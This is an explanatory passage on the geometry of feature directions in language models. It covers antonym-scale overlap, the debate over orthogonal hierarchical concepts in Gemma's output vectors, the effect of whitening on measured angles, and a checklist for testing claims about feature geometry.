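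Other overlaps occur between features with different meanings. Kozlowski and colleagues previously found that directions for scales such as kind–cruel overlap in token embeddings, much as human ratings on those scales do. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the study on hidden states. They gave the models prompts such as "Define the word", averaged the activations for each word, and built 32 directions from pairs of antonyms. The positions of 360 words along these directions correlated with people's ratings at between 0.3 and just over 0.8.

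The first three principal components of the 32 directions accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variance in Llama 3.2 3B and more than 33 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B. If the directions were perpendicular and equally long, any three of them would account for 9 per cent. Moving a word along one direction also changed the model's rating of it on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the directions.

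These two models are in opposite groups on Guha's embedding measure, with scores of 0.29 for the smaller and 0.04 for the larger. If embeddings were a good guide, the larger model's features would have overlapped much less than the smaller model's, so its low score was misleading, at least for these features. The test is limited because it covers only scales that people use to judge things, and many of these share a good–bad component. Less related features could overlap far less.

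### Right angles among nonsense categories

A dispute about concept hierarchies shows that finding nearly perpendicular features would prove less than it seems to. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model represents a narrower concept by adding a perpendicular refinement to a broader one. If a is the vector for "animal" and b the vector for "mammal", then a should be perpendicular to b − a, so changing the kind of animal would leave the "animal" component unchanged. They tested this with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word relations, in the output vectors of Google's Gemma model, and found the predicted right angles. Categories such as mammal, bird and fish formed the corners of simplices, which generalise triangles to more dimensions.

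*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges these results with a control experiment that applied the same procedure to emotions and to five made-up categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. The made-up categories showed the same right angles and simplices as the animals. Joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

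The critics argued that random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. That explains the simplices, but not quite the right angles between a and b − a. If a and b were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between a and b − a would be −0.71, rather than the 0 of a right angle.

The missing ingredient is that the broader category contains the narrower one's words. Take 100 random unit vectors that are all nearly perpendicular, and call their average a. Let b be the average of 25 of them. The inner product of a with itself is 1/100. Only the 25 shared words contribute to the inner product of a with b, and they give 25/(100 × 25), which is also 1/100. So a is perpendicular to b − a whatever the words mean. (The published procedure uses a more elaborate estimate than an average, but the shared words have a similar effect.)

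Park and colleagues accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and added several. With randomly shuffled output vectors, the right angles remained as long as the broader category included the narrower one's words. When they estimated the two concepts from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This answers the main objection by showing that mammal words have about as much of the "animal" component as animal words in general do, which random words would not.

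Even a real right angle does not necessarily mean that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet's tree occur together more often. They assume that this tendency depends only on tree distance, and that the inner products of word vectors match it. "Bird" and "fish" are equally far from "animal", so their vectors have the same inner product with the vector for "animal", which is therefore perpendicular to the difference between them.

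Their theory also predicts that the leading principal components separate plants from animals first, then birds from fish, and so on down the tree. Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word2vec, which learns only which words occur near each other, and in Gemma's output vectors.

All these results concern output vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence from Park and colleagues is limited to the output layer and to single-token concepts, which excludes names such as "Babe Ruth". We can infer little from this evidence about how middle layers represent hierarchies.

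### The choice of inner product

Park and colleagues whitened the output vectors before measuring angles. They had theoretical reasons for this, but whitening changes the angles. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. If the vocabulary varies three times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, whitening turns them into multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Whitening tends to remove overlap between any two groups of words that share a high-variance direction.

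The angle between joy and sadness depends on this choice and on the details of the estimate. When Park estimated both concepts from the critics' word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22. Park and colleagues also argued that some contexts make both "joy" and "sadness" more likely, so their inner product need not make the two opposites. The critics replied that it is awkward to steer a model from one concept to its opposite in a space where the two are not opposed. Both positions are reasonable, because the meaning of an angle depends on how it is used.

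The leverage ratio of Borobia and colleagues avoids the problem because it does not change when the whole space is stretched after the vectors have been scaled. However, it does not reveal a direction that the vectors share, because the best linear probes cancel that direction. Vectors can therefore have a good leverage ratio and still have large ordinary cosines.

### Checks for a claim about feature geometry

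A low cosine between two feature directions can come from the dimension, the estimation procedure, the coordinates or the model. Separating these takes several checks:

1. Specify the vectors, the layer and the texts. Results for output vectors, hidden states and decoder directions are not interchangeable.
2. Use the same statistic for the measurement and the theory. A formula for the largest cosine needs the largest cosine.
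3. Run the whole procedure on controls, including shuffled words in categories of the same size and nesting, and a randomly initialised copy of the model.
4. Estimate each direction twice from separate examples. Noise pushes cosines towards zero, so if every estimate is half noise by squared length, a true cosine of 0.5 will measure about 0.25.
5. Report the angles before and after centring and whitening.
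6. Group directions that belong to one multi-dimensional feature, and give more weight to pairs that are often active together.
7. Change the hidden state along one direction and measure what happens to the model's use of the others.

Testing whether embeddings predict feature geometry requires applying the same measure to both in many models. The existing figures don't allow this. SmolLM2-135M has very crowded embeddings, with a mean cosine of 0.45, but its last-layer autoencoder is only 3 per cent above the minimum interference. Qwen3-8B has well-spread embeddings, but its middle-layer autoencoder is 20 per cent above the minimum. This order is the reverse of what Guha's hypothesis would suggest, but the embedding figures are ordinary cosines and the autoencoder figures are leverage ratios, which ignore a shared direction. Computing both statistics for both sets of vectors would require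 little more than the released weights.
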